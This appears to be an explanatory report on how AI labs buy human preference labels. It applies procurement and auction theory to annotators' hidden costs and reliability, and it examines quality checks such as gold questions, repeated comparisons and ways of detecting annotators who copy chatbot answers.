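# Buying human preference labels when annotators' costs and reliability are both private

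## What a lab buys when it pays for preference labels

A preference label is a person's recorded judgement of which of two responses to a prompt is better. Labs are companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They buy these labels in bulk and train their models to produce the kind of response that people chose. Annotators, the people who make the judgements, may work for the lab, through a crowd platform, or for a vendor. A vendor recruits and manages annotators and sells their labels to labs.

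A lab wants preference labels that are cheap and carefully made, but it knows neither the lowest pay each annotator would accept nor how carefully each one works. The two may be connected, for example if the people who accept the lowest pay also work the least carefully. Governments have the same problem when they buy roads and school meals, and economists have built a theory of procurement around it. Very few researchers have applied that theory to preference labels, so much of what one can say about buying them well comes from other markets. Unlike roads, labels reflect the tastes and values of the people who make them, so a price that attracts one group and puts off another changes whose preferences end up in the training data, and therefore what the model learns.

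### From a comparison to a trained model

Each label belongs to a record containing a prompt x, two candidate responses y₁ and y₂, and the annotator's choice Z, which equals 1 if the annotator preferred y₁ and 0 otherwise. For example, the annotator might read a question about a tax rule and two model-written answers, then click the better one. Labs ask for comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book about training models on human feedback. Many interfaces also let annotators rate how much better the chosen response is on a five- or eight-point scale, but labs commonly reduce the rating to a plain choice before training. The label records only that the annotator judged one response better than the other, and both may contain errors.

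The standard use of these records is to train a reward model, a second network that gives any response a score r(x, y). Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, give the usual formula for turning two scores into a predicted choice, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Only the difference between the scores matters. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen; a lead of one point raises that to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. Training adjusts the network to assign the highest probability it can to the annotators' choices. The lab then has the main model write new responses, scores them with the reward model, and uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference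 optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the main model directly on the pairs, making the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one.

Both methods rest on an assumption about people. A label should behave like the vote of one person drawn at random from the population, so that if a share p of people would prefer y₁, the annotator picks y₁ with probability p. Real annotators get tired, lack the expertise, or click to get to the next task. Liu and colleagues therefore suppose that an annotator considers a comparison properly with some probability and otherwise tosses a coin. That probability is the annotator's reliability, η (the Greek letter eta). Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, put the result in one line:

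P(Z = 1) = 1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

If 80% of people would prefer the first response in a comparison, fully reliable annotators choose it 80% of the time, and the score gap that fits their choices under Bradley-Terry is 1.39. Annotators with η = 0.5 choose it 65% of the time, and the gap shrinks to 0.62. At η = 0 the labels contain no information. Under this model, random clicking shrinks the score differences between responses but does not turn the reward model against what most people want, so the lab must buy more labels to detect the same difference. Liu and colleagues cite several studies that found noise above 20% in many preference datasets.

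### How far labs still rely on people

Labs have substitutes for paid annotators. Another model can compare the responses, a method called AI feedback. Where a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics, the lab can pair a correct response with an incorrect one without needing a judge. Users also supply labels for free when ChatGPT shows them two responses and asks which they prefer. Unlike hired annotators, users know what they were asking for, but Cai and Li point out that they have no incentive to choose carefully.

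Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 nobody has released an open model with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Many new teams use AI feedback or ready-made reward models because human data costs so much to organise. But Cai and Li describe teams of full-time annotators at major companies, and Lambert says professional workforces currently produce the datasets for the most popular models. Neither source gives the number of annotators or the share of preference data they produce.

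The vendors' revenues are better, though indirect, evidence of demand. Mercor, founded in 2023 as a hiring service, now supplies experts and training data to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and about 91% of that came from companies that build foundation models. The Information found those figures in a financial document, and *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relayed them. In November Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, as its chief executive Foody announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026).

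These sums cover much more than pairwise labels. Contractors now also write rubrics, the scoring guides labs use to grade and train models. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) likens this work to designing a bar exam. Foody's announcement is mostly about evaluations and simulated workplaces where AI agents practise. Labs are clearly spending more on human judgement, but it is unclear whether they are spending more on preference labels in the narrow sense. The pay figures below have the same limitation, since job boards and vendors group the different kinds of work together.

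### How labs buy labels

A lab can employ annotators directly, recruit them through a crowd platform such as Prolific, or hire a vendor. Vendors such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors, and present themselves as something like Uber for AI-training talent, according to Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025). Crowd platforms have also moved toward experts, who now make up 30% of Prolific's participants, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

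Lambert describes vendor contracts from the buyer's side. The lab and vendor first agree on instructions, a long document full of corner cases and priorities. A smaller contract, worth around $500,000, might then run for six weeks with weekly deliveries. The lab expects to discard a larger share of the early batches, while annotators and engineers are still working out what the instructions mean, and hopes to see the model improve by week four or five. A lab cannot stock up on preference labels a year ahead, because they work best when the responses being compared come from the model in training or a close relative. It also cannot easily delay the work, because vendors book annotators in popular fields such as coding and mathematics weeks in advance. Lambert thinks labs have probably wasted millions of dollars on data that never reached a final model.

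Pay varies widely. The job board AITraining.jobs put typical advertised pay on 5 December 2026 at $35 to $150 an hour, with a median of $50 across 3,262 advertised rates. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by PYMNTS, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, specialists in condensed matter physics $170 and software engineers up to $120. Anthropic told AFP that it requires data labellers to be paid at least $16 an hour.

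Much of the spread comes from the platform and not from the work. The same job board compares platforms field by field in AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which gives these median advertised rates for early December 2026:

| Field | Highest-paying platform | Lowest-paying platform |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | Handshake AI, $180 | Invisible, $37 |
| Law | IXO, $141 | RWS TrainAI Community, $20 |
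| Finance and accounting | Surge AI, $180 | Volga Partners, $18 |
| Software and IT | IXO, $110 | Rise Data Labs, $30 |

Some of these gaps arise because platforms hire in different countries, but large gaps remain among roles open to US residents. For these roles, the best-paying platform in the typical kind of work advertises 4.35 times the rate of the worst-paying one, and in law, medicine and finance taken together the ratio is 12.5. These are advertised rates, and the roles surely differ in difficulty and in the seniority they require. Even so, gaps this large make it hard to conclude that labs have found the going price for a careful judgement.

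In November 2026, Mercor's site listed an average contracted rate of $90 an hour and daily payouts above $4 million. About 30,000 contractors share that daily total, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Star. That comes to about $133 per person per day, or an hour and a half at the average rate, so most of them work part-time or intermittently. Contractors receive roughly two-thirds of what Mercor's customers pay, so a lab pays about $135 an hour for an annotator who earns $90.

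Annotators have to qualify before they earn anything. Mercor uses an AI system to interview recruits by video. In the first-person essay *I Work in Hollywood*, a television worker recalls ten applications, twenty unpaid hours of tests and an interview with an AI recruiter before getting a first contract at $52 an hour. In this one account, the applicant bore the burden of screening. Once work begins, labs and vendors have experts re-judge a sample of each annotator's comparisons, or they add questions whose answers they already know.

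The other choice is whether to pay by the hour or by the task. Mercor's *Incentive Structures*, a guide for labs, argues for hourly pay. An annotator on a fixed fee per task earns more by going faster and will skip long or difficult comparisons in favour of short ones, so the lab ends up with careless labels on an unrepresentative set of prompts. The lab also has to recalculate the fee whenever the instructions change, which Mercor says is almost certain to happen within a month. Hourly pay instead rewards working slowly, which vendors try to limit with time-tracking software and checks on unusually slow workers. Mixed schemes include an hourly wage plus a bonus per task, or a cap on paid time.

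Mercor has a financial interest in its advice because it sells hourly labour, but the arithmetic behind the advice is sound. If a task pays $2, an annotator who carefully completes twelve an hour earns $24, while one who skims forty earns $80. A lab that pays by the task therefore needs a way to tell careful labels from skimmed ones.

A lab that buys labels through a vendor receives a file of choices. Unless the contract provides for more, it does not learn who made them, what those people earned, how long they looked at each pair, or how many of the choices a second person reviewed. According to Mercor's guide, a vendor with a fixed price per task keeps every dollar it saves, so it has reason to find the cheapest labour, review as little as it can and keep its management of annotators secret. Mercor's alternative is "cost-plus" pricing, in which lab and vendor agree on the annotators' pay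 and the vendor adds a fixed percentage. The lab then at least sees the pay rate, but the vendor's cut grows with that rate, and Mercor concedes that vendors may recommend people who are more qualified, and more expensive, than the job requires.

Annotators also sign strict non-disclosure agreements, so a lab will seldom hear from them if a vendor does not follow its stated review process. Lambert describes data companies repeatedly failing to supply what they had contracted to supply until the customer threatened legal or financial action. A lab that buys through a vendor therefore has to worry about both the annotator, whose work it never observes, and the vendor, which observes some of that work and has its own reasons not to disclose what it sees.

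### Cost, reliability and effort

Whatever the channel, the lab lacks three pieces of information.

A lab does not know each annotator's cost, c, which is the lowest pay at which that person would do the work. Cost depends on how fast someone reads, how much they enjoy the task and what else they could be doing, which changes with the job market. According to an extract on the research blog beSpacific, postings on Handshake, a job site for students and recent graduates, fell by more than 16% in a year while applications per listing rose 26%. Many educated people would now accept less than they would have a year before, but no lab can tell which ones or how much less. One way to find out is to offer less. Wilkins reports in *Short Changed* that Mercor ended thousands of contracts and restarted the work at much lower rates. The annotators who came back revealed that their costs were no higher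 than the new rate, but not how carefully they would work at it.

Reliability is also hidden, and the labels reveal little about it. Suppose an annotator picks the first response in 60% of comparisons. Cai and Li show that this rate fits two annotators equally well: a fully attentive person whose careful judgement favours the first response 60% of the time, and someone who would always favour the first response on reflection but attends to only one comparison in five and chooses at random in the rest. A lab cannot tell the two apart from their choices without some outside knowledge of what careful people would say.

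Effort is the part of reliability that an annotator can change after signing the contract. Someone who was careful in the qualification test may read less closely in week three, when nobody seems to be checking and they need the money.

Adverse selection occurs when a buyer's terms attract suppliers who are worse in ways the buyer cannot see. Suppose a lab offers $1.00 per label to annotators who all value their time at $30 an hour. Someone who reads both responses properly needs three minutes, so each label costs them $1.50 of time and they decline. Someone who skims the pair in one minute spends only $0.50 of time and accepts. The lab unintentionally hires the annotators who skim. This example assumes that careful annotators have higher costs per label, but an expert may be both quick and accurate.

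Moral hazard arises after the deal, when a supplier lowers effort because the buyer cannot observe it. It is the only one of these problems that researchers have modelled specifically for preference labels. In Liu and colleagues' model, the company offers a contract, the annotator chooses a level of η and makes the effort it requires, and the company sees only an imperfect signal of that choice.

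An information rent is the pay above cost that a supplier gets because the buyer does not know the supplier's cost. If a lab offers everyone $50 an hour, a person who would have worked for $30 earns $20 an hour in rent. The lab would like to offer that person $30, but it doesn't know who would accept that rate, and those who would have no reason to say so.

### An auction on price alone

Vendors today mostly post a rate that annotators can accept or decline. Procurement theory instead starts with suppliers who compete by naming their prices. The simplest version to reason about is the sealed-bid second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. It comes from general auction theory but applies easily to labels.

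Suppose a lab needs one annotator for a batch of comparisons and three people apply. Ada's cost is $0.80 per label, Ben's is $1.20 and Carla's is $2.00. Each submits a sealed bid. The lab hires the lowest bidder and pays the second-lowest bid. If all three bid their true costs, Ada wins and earns $1.20 per label, $0.40 more than her cost.

Ada would not do better by exaggerating. If she bids $1.00, she still wins and earns $1.20 a label, because Ben's bid sets her pay. If she bids $1.30, Ben undercuts her and she loses a job that would have made her a profit of $0.40 a label. Bidding low doesn't help her either, since a bid of $0.50 also earns $1.20. Ben could win by bidding $0.70, but Ada's bid would then set his pay at $0.80, and he would lose $0.40 on every label.

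The same reasoning applies to any number of bidders. If the lowest of the other bids is m, an annotator with cost c earns m − c per label if she wins and nothing if she loses, so she wants to win when m is above c and lose when m is below it. Bidding exactly c achieves this whatever the others bid, so she doesn't have to guess their costs. If the winner were instead paid her own bid, Ada would try to bid just under Ben. If she misjudged him and asked for $1.25, the lab would hire Ben even though his cost is higher.

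The lab pays for this honesty. If it had known Ada's cost, it could have paid her $0.80 per label instead of $1.20. The extra $0.40 is her information rent, which comes to $40,000 on 100,000 labels. A published maximum price of $1.00 would lower her pay to $1.00, but the lab would get no labels if the cheapest applicant needed $1.10.

Rents grow when the lab needs more people from the same small pool. To hire two of the three for equal shares of the work and still get honest bids, the lab must pay each of them the lowest losing bid, Carla's $2.00. One label from each costs Ada and Ben $2.00 in total, and the lab pays $4.00. The rents would be small with hundreds of applicants whose costs are close together. They might not be small with three specialists in condensed matter physics, who could also collude more easily. If the lab is hiring only one person and Ada persuades Ben to bid $2.00,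 her pay rises to $2.00.

Neither the rule that picks the winner nor the rule that sets the pay depends on the quality of the labels. Vickrey's analysis didn't need to account for quality because it dealt with sales in which every bidder competes for the same thing, whereas labels from different annotators vary in quality. Suppose Ada's reliability is 0.2 and Ben's is 0.9. On a comparison that 80% of people would decide for the first response, Ada chooses it 56% of the time and Ben 77%. By a standard measure of statistical information, the lab would need about 28 of Ada's labels to learn as much about the true 80% as it learns from one of Ben's, even if it knew how reliable each of them was. At $1.20 each, those 28 labels cost nearly $34, while Ben would have won and supplied his one label for $2.00 if Ada had not been in the auction.

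A fourth applicant, Dan, intends to click without reading, so his cost is $0.05 a label. His best bid is his true cost. He wins, and the lab pays him $0.80 a label for choices no better than coin tosses. If Dan doesn't apply, Ada wins at $1.20 a label and has a similar incentive to stop reading. Reading the responses costs her $0.80 a label, which leaves a profit of $0.40. If she stops reading and her cost falls to $0.05, her profit rises to $1.15.

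## How label quality can be measured when there is no right answer

In the price-only auction, Dan can earn $0.80 a label without reading anything, because his pay does not depend on what he clicks. A lab that wants to pay for quality has to measure it first, which is harder for preference labels than for most data. A supervisor can mark a label wrong when an annotator labels a photograph of a dog as a cat, but cannot call it a mistake when an annotator prefers the shorter of two decent answers, even if the supervisor disagrees.

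The trained model's performance is a poor measure of label quality. Labs train on labels from many people, often mixed with AI-generated data, so they can't trace a weak model back to one annotator. They may not notice the damage either. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on a public set of Anthropic's preference labels after reversing some of the labels at random. With 10% reversed, accuracy at predicting people's choices fell by only 0.9 percentage points, too little to prompt an audit. Annotators who toss a coin on one comparison in five would do the same damage, since half their tosses would match the careful choice.

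The lab therefore has to judge the labels themselves. It cannot infer an annotator's reliability η from their choices alone, so it needs a second answer to compare each choice with.

### Checking against an expert

The usual source of a second answer is an expert, such as a manager or senior annotator, who labels a sample of the same comparisons. The lab counts how often the two people agree. Experts also have preferences and can waver. Let p be the chance that this particular annotator, reading carefully, would choose the first response, and pₑ the chance that the expert does. In the coin-toss model of Liu and colleagues, the annotator's actual chance is q = 1/2 + η(p − 1/2). They agree if both choose the first response or both choose the second:

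P(agree) = q·pₑ + (1 − q)(1 − pₑ) = 1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(pₑ − 1/2)

The agreement coefficient κ (the Greek letter kappa) is the average of 4(p − 1/2)(pₑ − 1/2) over all the comparisons. It runs from −1 to 1, and it equals 1 only if both people are always certain and always on the same side. Substituting it gives the overall rate of agreement:

P(agree) = (1 + κη)/2

An annotator who never reads agrees with the expert half the time. A careful annotator agrees more often, by an amount that depends on κ, which is small when the comparisons are close. The table covers the case where the annotator and expert have identical careful preferences and every comparison is equally close. The last column gives the approximate number of checked labels a lab needs to tell an annotator with η = 1 from one with η = 0.8, with a 5% chance of each kind of mistake.

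| Chance that a careful reader picks the favoured response | κ | Agreement at η = 1 | Agreement at η = 0.8 | Checked labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.01 | 50.5% | 50.4% | 2.7 million |
| 65% | 0.09 | 54.5% | 53.6% | 33,000 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 68.0% | 64.4% | 1,900 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 90.5% | 82.4% | 190 |

When careful people choose almost at random between two responses, their choices reveal little about whether they read the text. For example, the public dataset HelpSteer contains a pair of short histories of the bed, both of which cover simple ancient platforms, medieval canopies and adjustable modern beds. If an expert disagrees with an annotator about that pair, the expert learns almost nothing about the annotator.

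Anthropic's dataset gives some idea of κ in practice. Wu cites 63% agreement between the company's researchers and its annotators, which implies that κη was 0.26. If those annotators were fully reliable, κ would also be 0.26, and a lab would need about 3,800 checks to distinguish η = 1 from η = 0.8. In Wu's own study, 50 people recruited through Prolific matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

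Liu and colleagues estimated how close the comparisons are in four public datasets. They then computed the lowest error rate that any test could achieve, with a given number of checked labels, when distinguishing a fully reliable annotator from one below a penalty threshold such as 0.8. Reaching a reasonable error rate took 100 to 500 checked labels per annotator on PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. It took far fewer on Skywork, where most of the preferences are clear.

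Even 100 to 500 is optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the test can use the true probability behind each comparison, which no expert knows. A lab that only counts agreements will need more. The estimates of closeness also come from imperfect sources: reward models for PKU-SafeRLHF and Skywork, averaged human ratings for HelpSteer, and GPT-4's scores for UltraFeedback. The practical conclusion probably still holds. If an annotator labels 1,000 comparisons a week and the lab reviews everyone weekly, an expert has to redo a few hundred labels for each annotator. Liu and colleagues point out that the lab could then hire the experts to do the labelling, but would still need a way to assess them.

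Expert checks also can't separate κ from η, however many the lab runs, because agreement depends only on their product. A 60% agreement rate fits both a fully reliable annotator with κ = 0.2 and an annotator with κ = 0.8 who reads one comparison in four. Unless the lab knows κ from another source, it can't tell whether an annotator is careful but has different values from the expert, or shares the expert's values but is careless.

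### Showing the same comparison twice

Liu and colleagues propose taking the second answer from the annotator instead. The lab puts some comparisons into the annotator's queue twice, well apart, and counts how often the two choices match. Someone who tosses a coin will match half the time. Someone who reads carefully will usually repeat the earlier choice but may waver, and the model sets the chance of a reversal at δ/2. The chance of a match is then

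P(match) = η(1 − δ/2) + (1 − η)/2 = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

This has the same form as the formula for expert checking, with 1 − δ in place of κ, so repeats carry more information than expert checks whenever 1 − δ is larger than κ. With δ = 0.02, the value Liu and colleagues use in their main calculations, a fully reliable annotator matches 99% of the time and one with η = 0.8 matches 89% of the time. The lab needs about 60 repeats to tell them apart at the error rates used in the table, or about 200 if δ is 0.2. Each repeat costs the same as one more ordinary label and needs no expert.

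Liu and colleagues compared the two methods by simulation, drawing 10,000 sets of answers for each setting. Over a wide range of sample sizes, repeats gave fewer errors than the theoretical minimum for expert checking. The advantage was greatest on PKU-SafeRLHF, where most comparisons are close. Because the simulated annotators followed the formula above, the result applies to real people only if their δ is small.

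How well repeated comparisons measure label quality depends on why a comparison is close. Out of 100 people, 55 may firmly prefer one response and 45 the other. Each would then make the same choice next week, so repeats would work well where an expert check would fail. But the split may also be close because hardly anyone cares, and then even careful annotators will often reverse themselves.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines repeat ratings in PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. It compares pairs of ratings that the same person gave to the same or nearly the same exchange. In 136 of 683 pairs, about 20%, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good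 role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

These were ratings of single responses, and a rating can change a lot without changing which of two responses a person prefers, so they don't give a value for δ. But they suggest that δ varies with the content, so a lab should repeat comparisons on which people are likely to have a view, and measure δ on annotators it already trusts. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the inconsistency persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, so inattention cannot explain all of it.

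Annotators' consistency also correlates with their opinions. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were, and the more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher than the other half. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A lab that screens for consistency may therefore unintentionally end up with a stricter model.

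The formula for repeats also assumes that someone who reads a comparison the first time reads it the second time too. If attention on the two occasions were independent, η² would replace η, and an annotator with a reliability of 0.8 would appear to have a reliability of 0.64. Annotators would still rank in the right order, but a lab with a fixed pass mark would fail some who deserved to pass.

A more serious weakness is that careless annotators may not choose at random. Someone who always picks the longer response will make the same choice whenever a comparison is repeated, so they score 100% for consistency without reading a word and beat a careful annotator who sometimes has second thoughts. Swapping the two responses between showings can catch someone who always clicks on the left, but not someone who always picks the longer response, because swapping doesn't change the lengths.

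These labels also do more harm than random ones, because they train the reward model to favour long responses. If the lab pays a bonus for consistency, following the rule is the easiest way to earn it. Honest annotators can produce a milder version of the same problem. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both can be perfectly consistent, so repeating the same comparisons will not reveal that they are answering different questions.

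The lab might ask annotators to explain their choices to check that they read the text, but a fluent explanation is weak evidence that someone weighed the two responses before choosing. In a similar setup tested by Wu, participants chose between two AI responses and then wrote a justification. In 200 trials, the page showed them the response they had rejected and told them they had picked it. They failed to notice 91% of the time. The justifications they wrote in these cases did not differ in length or timing from genuine ones, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response.

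### Gold questions

An annotator who always picks the longer response will get a comparison wrong when that response is plainly worse. If the lab hides enough of these comparisons, called gold questions, among the ordinary ones, it can catch annotators who follow such rules as well as those who click at random.

For a gold question, κ in the agreement formula is close to 1, because anyone who reads the question carefully should get it right. Fully reliable annotators answer correctly every time, and those with η = 0.8 answer correctly 90% of the time. An annotator with η = 0.8 therefore has less than a 5% chance of answering 29 gold questions without a mistake. The lab knows the answers in advance, so it doesn't need an expert to check each annotator.

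*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives two criteria for choosing the gold questions used to test annotators. The answer must be nearly certain, since otherwise a wrong answer might reflect an unusual opinion. The question must also match the ordinary ones in format and kind of material, since an annotator who can spot the test will work carefully only on the test. The paper recommends a few tens of gold questions, or up to a hundred, because annotators can learn to recognise a small set.

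Finding enough test questions by hand would be slow, so Liu, Cai and colleagues use a reward model. It estimates the probability that people prefer one response to the other, and the lab keeps the comparisons where the estimate is closest to 0 or 1. They tried this on six preference datasets. Among the tenth of comparisons where the model was most certain, its prediction matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time on most of the datasets. That still leaves some wrong answers, so they suggest having experts review the candidates. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of text annotation, instead took its four test questions from items on which people had already agreed strongly.

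Liu, Cai and colleagues then ran an experiment on Prolific with 90 annotators. Each annotator chose the safer response in nine pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Two of the nine pairs were gold questions. For 45 annotators, these looked like all the others. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added instruction such as "please select Response 2", a common attention check in surveys. Everyone received £1, and those who got both gold questions right received another £0.50. The task description announced this bonus in advance.

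The remaining seven questions measured quality. Among people with disguised gold questions, those who got both right scored 92.2% on the other seven, and those who missed at least one scored 81.1%. With the openly labelled checks, the scores were 90.3% and 83.3%. The gap between the two groups was thus 11 percentage points with disguised questions and 7 with labelled ones.

The result is in the expected direction, but the evidence is thin. With 45 people in each condition and seven scored questions per person, chance could easily produce a difference of four points between the two gaps. Two gold questions are also far too few to judge an individual, because someone tossing a coin passes a quarter of the time and someone with η = 0.8 passes 81% of the time. The seven ordinary questions also had clear answers so that they could be scored, so the experiment doesn't show that people who pass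 gold questions are also careful with close comparisons.

There is reason to doubt that they always are. The coin-toss model supposes that annotators are equally likely to stop reading on easy and hard comparisons. Liu, Cai and colleagues also describe an alternative in which carelessness blurs an annotator's judgement instead of switching it off. The chance of choosing the first response is then

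P(Z = 1) = 1 / [1 + exp(−θ(r₁ − r₂))]

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores the two responses deserve and θ, between 0 and 1, measures care. The gold questions in their experiment had an estimated probability above 0.9999, which corresponds to a score gap of at least 9.2. An annotator with θ = 0.5 would still get such a question right 99% of the time. On an ordinary comparison that careful people decide 80 to 20, the same annotator would choose the favoured response only 67% of the time. If carelessness works this way, people can skim, pass every gold question, and supply poor labels on everything else. The lab would do better with somewhat less obvious questions, at the price of occasionally penalising a careful person who disagrees.

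The coin-toss model and the blurred-judgement model probably each describe some annotators. A lab could tell which model fits an annotator by checking whether their error rate on gold questions rises as the answers become less obvious.

Screening also costs money, since the lab normally has to pay the people whose work it throws away, so the low advertised price of crowd labels can be misleading. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers hired 41 crowdworkers to judge whether "they" in a sentence referred to one person or several. The researchers had to disregard 23 of them because of inattention and poor work, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33.

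### Agreement between annotators

A lab can also have several annotators label the same comparison and check how often they agree. If two annotators share careful preferences, they agree with probability 1/2 + 2η₁η₂(p − 1/2)². Close comparisons are as uninformative as in expert checking, and the other annotator may also be careless.

The Dawid-Skene method (1979) deals with the second problem by estimating the right answer to each question from how accurate each annotator seems to be, then estimating each annotator's accuracy from those answers. It repeats these two steps in turn. The method works well for photographs of dogs and cats, but it assumes that a right answer exists. Peer prediction, a newer family of methods, does not need one. In one version, correlated agreement, an annotator gains credit for matching a colleague on the same comparison and loses credit for matching that colleague's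 answer to a different comparison. Someone who always gives the most common answer matches equally often in both cases and so gains no net credit.

Both approaches assume that annotators who agree do so because they read the responses. If many annotators instead pick the longer response without reading, their answers will agree closely, and the careful minority may look unreliable.

### Annotators who ask an AI model

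An annotator can paste the prompt and both responses into a chatbot and click on whichever one it recommends. The number of preference annotators who do this is unknown, but there is evidence from similar work. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had paid crowdworkers to write free text, 44 had seen AI-written answers. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so some of the less experienced researchers may have missed such answers. They also cite a study in which 34% of participants on Prolific admitted using language models for open-ended questions. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

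Annotators may use AI less for preference labels than for writing tasks, because clicking takes less effort, or more, because it is harder to detect. Researchers who caught workers using AI relied mostly on writing style and suspiciously fast completion, but a click has no writing style, and an annotator can wait a minute before clicking. Some researchers disabled copying and pasting, but a worker can still photograph the screen.

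Copied answers can pass every measure described so far:

- On gold questions, the copier has the advantage that the lab may have picked them because a reward model was certain of the answer. A strong chatbot will usually get those right.
- On repeated comparisons, a chatbot will tend to give the same verdict each time, especially if the difference is clear.
- Two annotators who consult the same chatbot will agree with each other more than two people who think for themselves.
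- Expert checking offers little more protection. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models agreed with human annotators about as well as those annotators agreed with one another, across both easier and harder text-labelling tasks. Crowdworkers agreed with them less. On such tasks, a crowdworker could raise their score by secretly handing the work to a model.

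Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, examined a dataset of 10,461 preference comparisons. They found that GPT-4's choices correlated more closely with those of human labellers than one expert's choices did with another's.

Even when labels copied from a model agree well with human ones, the lab is paying a person's wage for something it could get from the model itself at much lower cost. The lab also mistakes them for independent human judgement. If the copied model has a bias, for example toward long or cautious answers, the next model will pick it up from the labels, and the lab will take it for what people want.

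Zhang and colleagues propose a way to detect annotators who copy a chatbot's answers, using the lab's own access to chatbots. The lab has a model answer the comparisons, groups them by its answers, and scores annotators within each group by correlated agreement. This score is how often two annotators match on the same comparison minus how often they match on different ones. Annotators therefore get credit only for agreement that the lab couldn't have predicted from the model's answers. Where the model prefers the first response, a copier chooses the first response nearly every time, so they match a colleague about as often on different comparisons as on the same one and score near zero. If two careful annotators both reject the model's choice on the same 20% of these comparisons, they match 100% of the time on the same comparison but only 68% of the time on different ones, so each scores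 0.32.

Zhang and colleagues tested the new method by replacing some of the labellers in the preference dataset with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% nearly always gave the most common answer. They measured how often each scoring method ranked a real labeller above a cheater, where guessing would give 0.5. Simple agreement averaged 0.65, Dawid-Skene 0.68, ordinary correlated agreement 0.70 and the new method 0.85. In the worst tenth of the trials, the three older methods scored 0.43 or below, so they ranked cheaters above real labellers more often than not, while the new method scored about 0.77 or below.

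This is the most promising result so far on copied preference labels, but the cheaters were simulated, and some of the "honest" labellers in the original data may have been cheating already. The lab also has to guess roughly which model the annotators are using. When Zhang and colleagues conditioned on one model's answers and the cheaters used another, much of the correlation caused by copying often remained. The method is designed for people who copy or guess on some comparisons and answer the rest honestly, so an annotator who reads the responses, consults a chatbot and blends the two judgements could still evade it.

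GPT-4 is also several generations old. The method works only if careful annotators share some judgements that a model does not predict. If newer models predict people's choices better, honest annotators will earn less credit, and those who happen to agree with the model will be hard to distinguish from those who copied it.

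## Whether cheap annotators are less reliable

A lab usually learns what pay an annotator will accept long before it learns how carefully they work. Hiring the lowest bidder in an auction saves money if cheap annotators are as careful as anyone else, but it tends to select the least reliable annotators if cheap ones are often careless. The right way to buy labels therefore depends on how cost and reliability are correlated.

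### Reasons for a link in either direction

An annotator's cost per label is the hourly pay they would accept multiplied by the time they spend on each label, so at the same hourly pay, careful readers cost more than people who skim or copy a chatbot's answer. Experts also have well-paid alternatives, which raises the hourly pay they would accept.

But expertise also saves time. Suppose a lawyer who wants $90 an hour needs two minutes to compare two answers about a lease, so each label costs her $3.00. Someone without legal training who would accept $20 an hour might need twelve minutes to look up the law, which would cost $4.00, and could still get it wrong. If they compare birthday poems instead and each annotator needs one minute, a label costs the lawyer $1.50 and the other annotator $0.33. Which annotator is cheaper therefore depends on the comparison, even though the lawyer's hourly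 rate is always higher.

Hourly pay also varies between countries for reasons that have little to do with skill. *CrossNews-UA* (2025) paid people to judge how similar two news stories were, at rates in line with Ukraine's minimum wage of $1.12 an hour. The American and British annotators in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* earned $12 an hour. *MRMR* (2025) paid annotators a base rate of $7 an hour to work on questions from their own academic majors, which was competitive with a teaching assistant's pay at their universities. At the institution behind *From Variance to Invariance* (2026), having a bachelor's degree raised a student assistant's pay only from €13.52 to €15.21 an hour.

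These are the rates researchers chose to pay, so they only put an upper limit on the costs of the people who accepted. But the rates differ more than tenfold between countries, so a lab that pools bids from several countries might find no overall correlation between cost and care even if the cheaper annotators within each country were less careful.

### How more bidders can lower quality

Two annotators with the same cost may differ in reliability, so the lab cares about the average at each cost. Lopomo, Persico and Villa (2022), in *Optimal Procurement with Quality Concerns*, write this average as v(c), the value a buyer can expect from a supplier with cost c. Here, the buyer is the lab and the supplier is an annotator selling a label. If v(c) rises with c, cheap annotators are worse on average.

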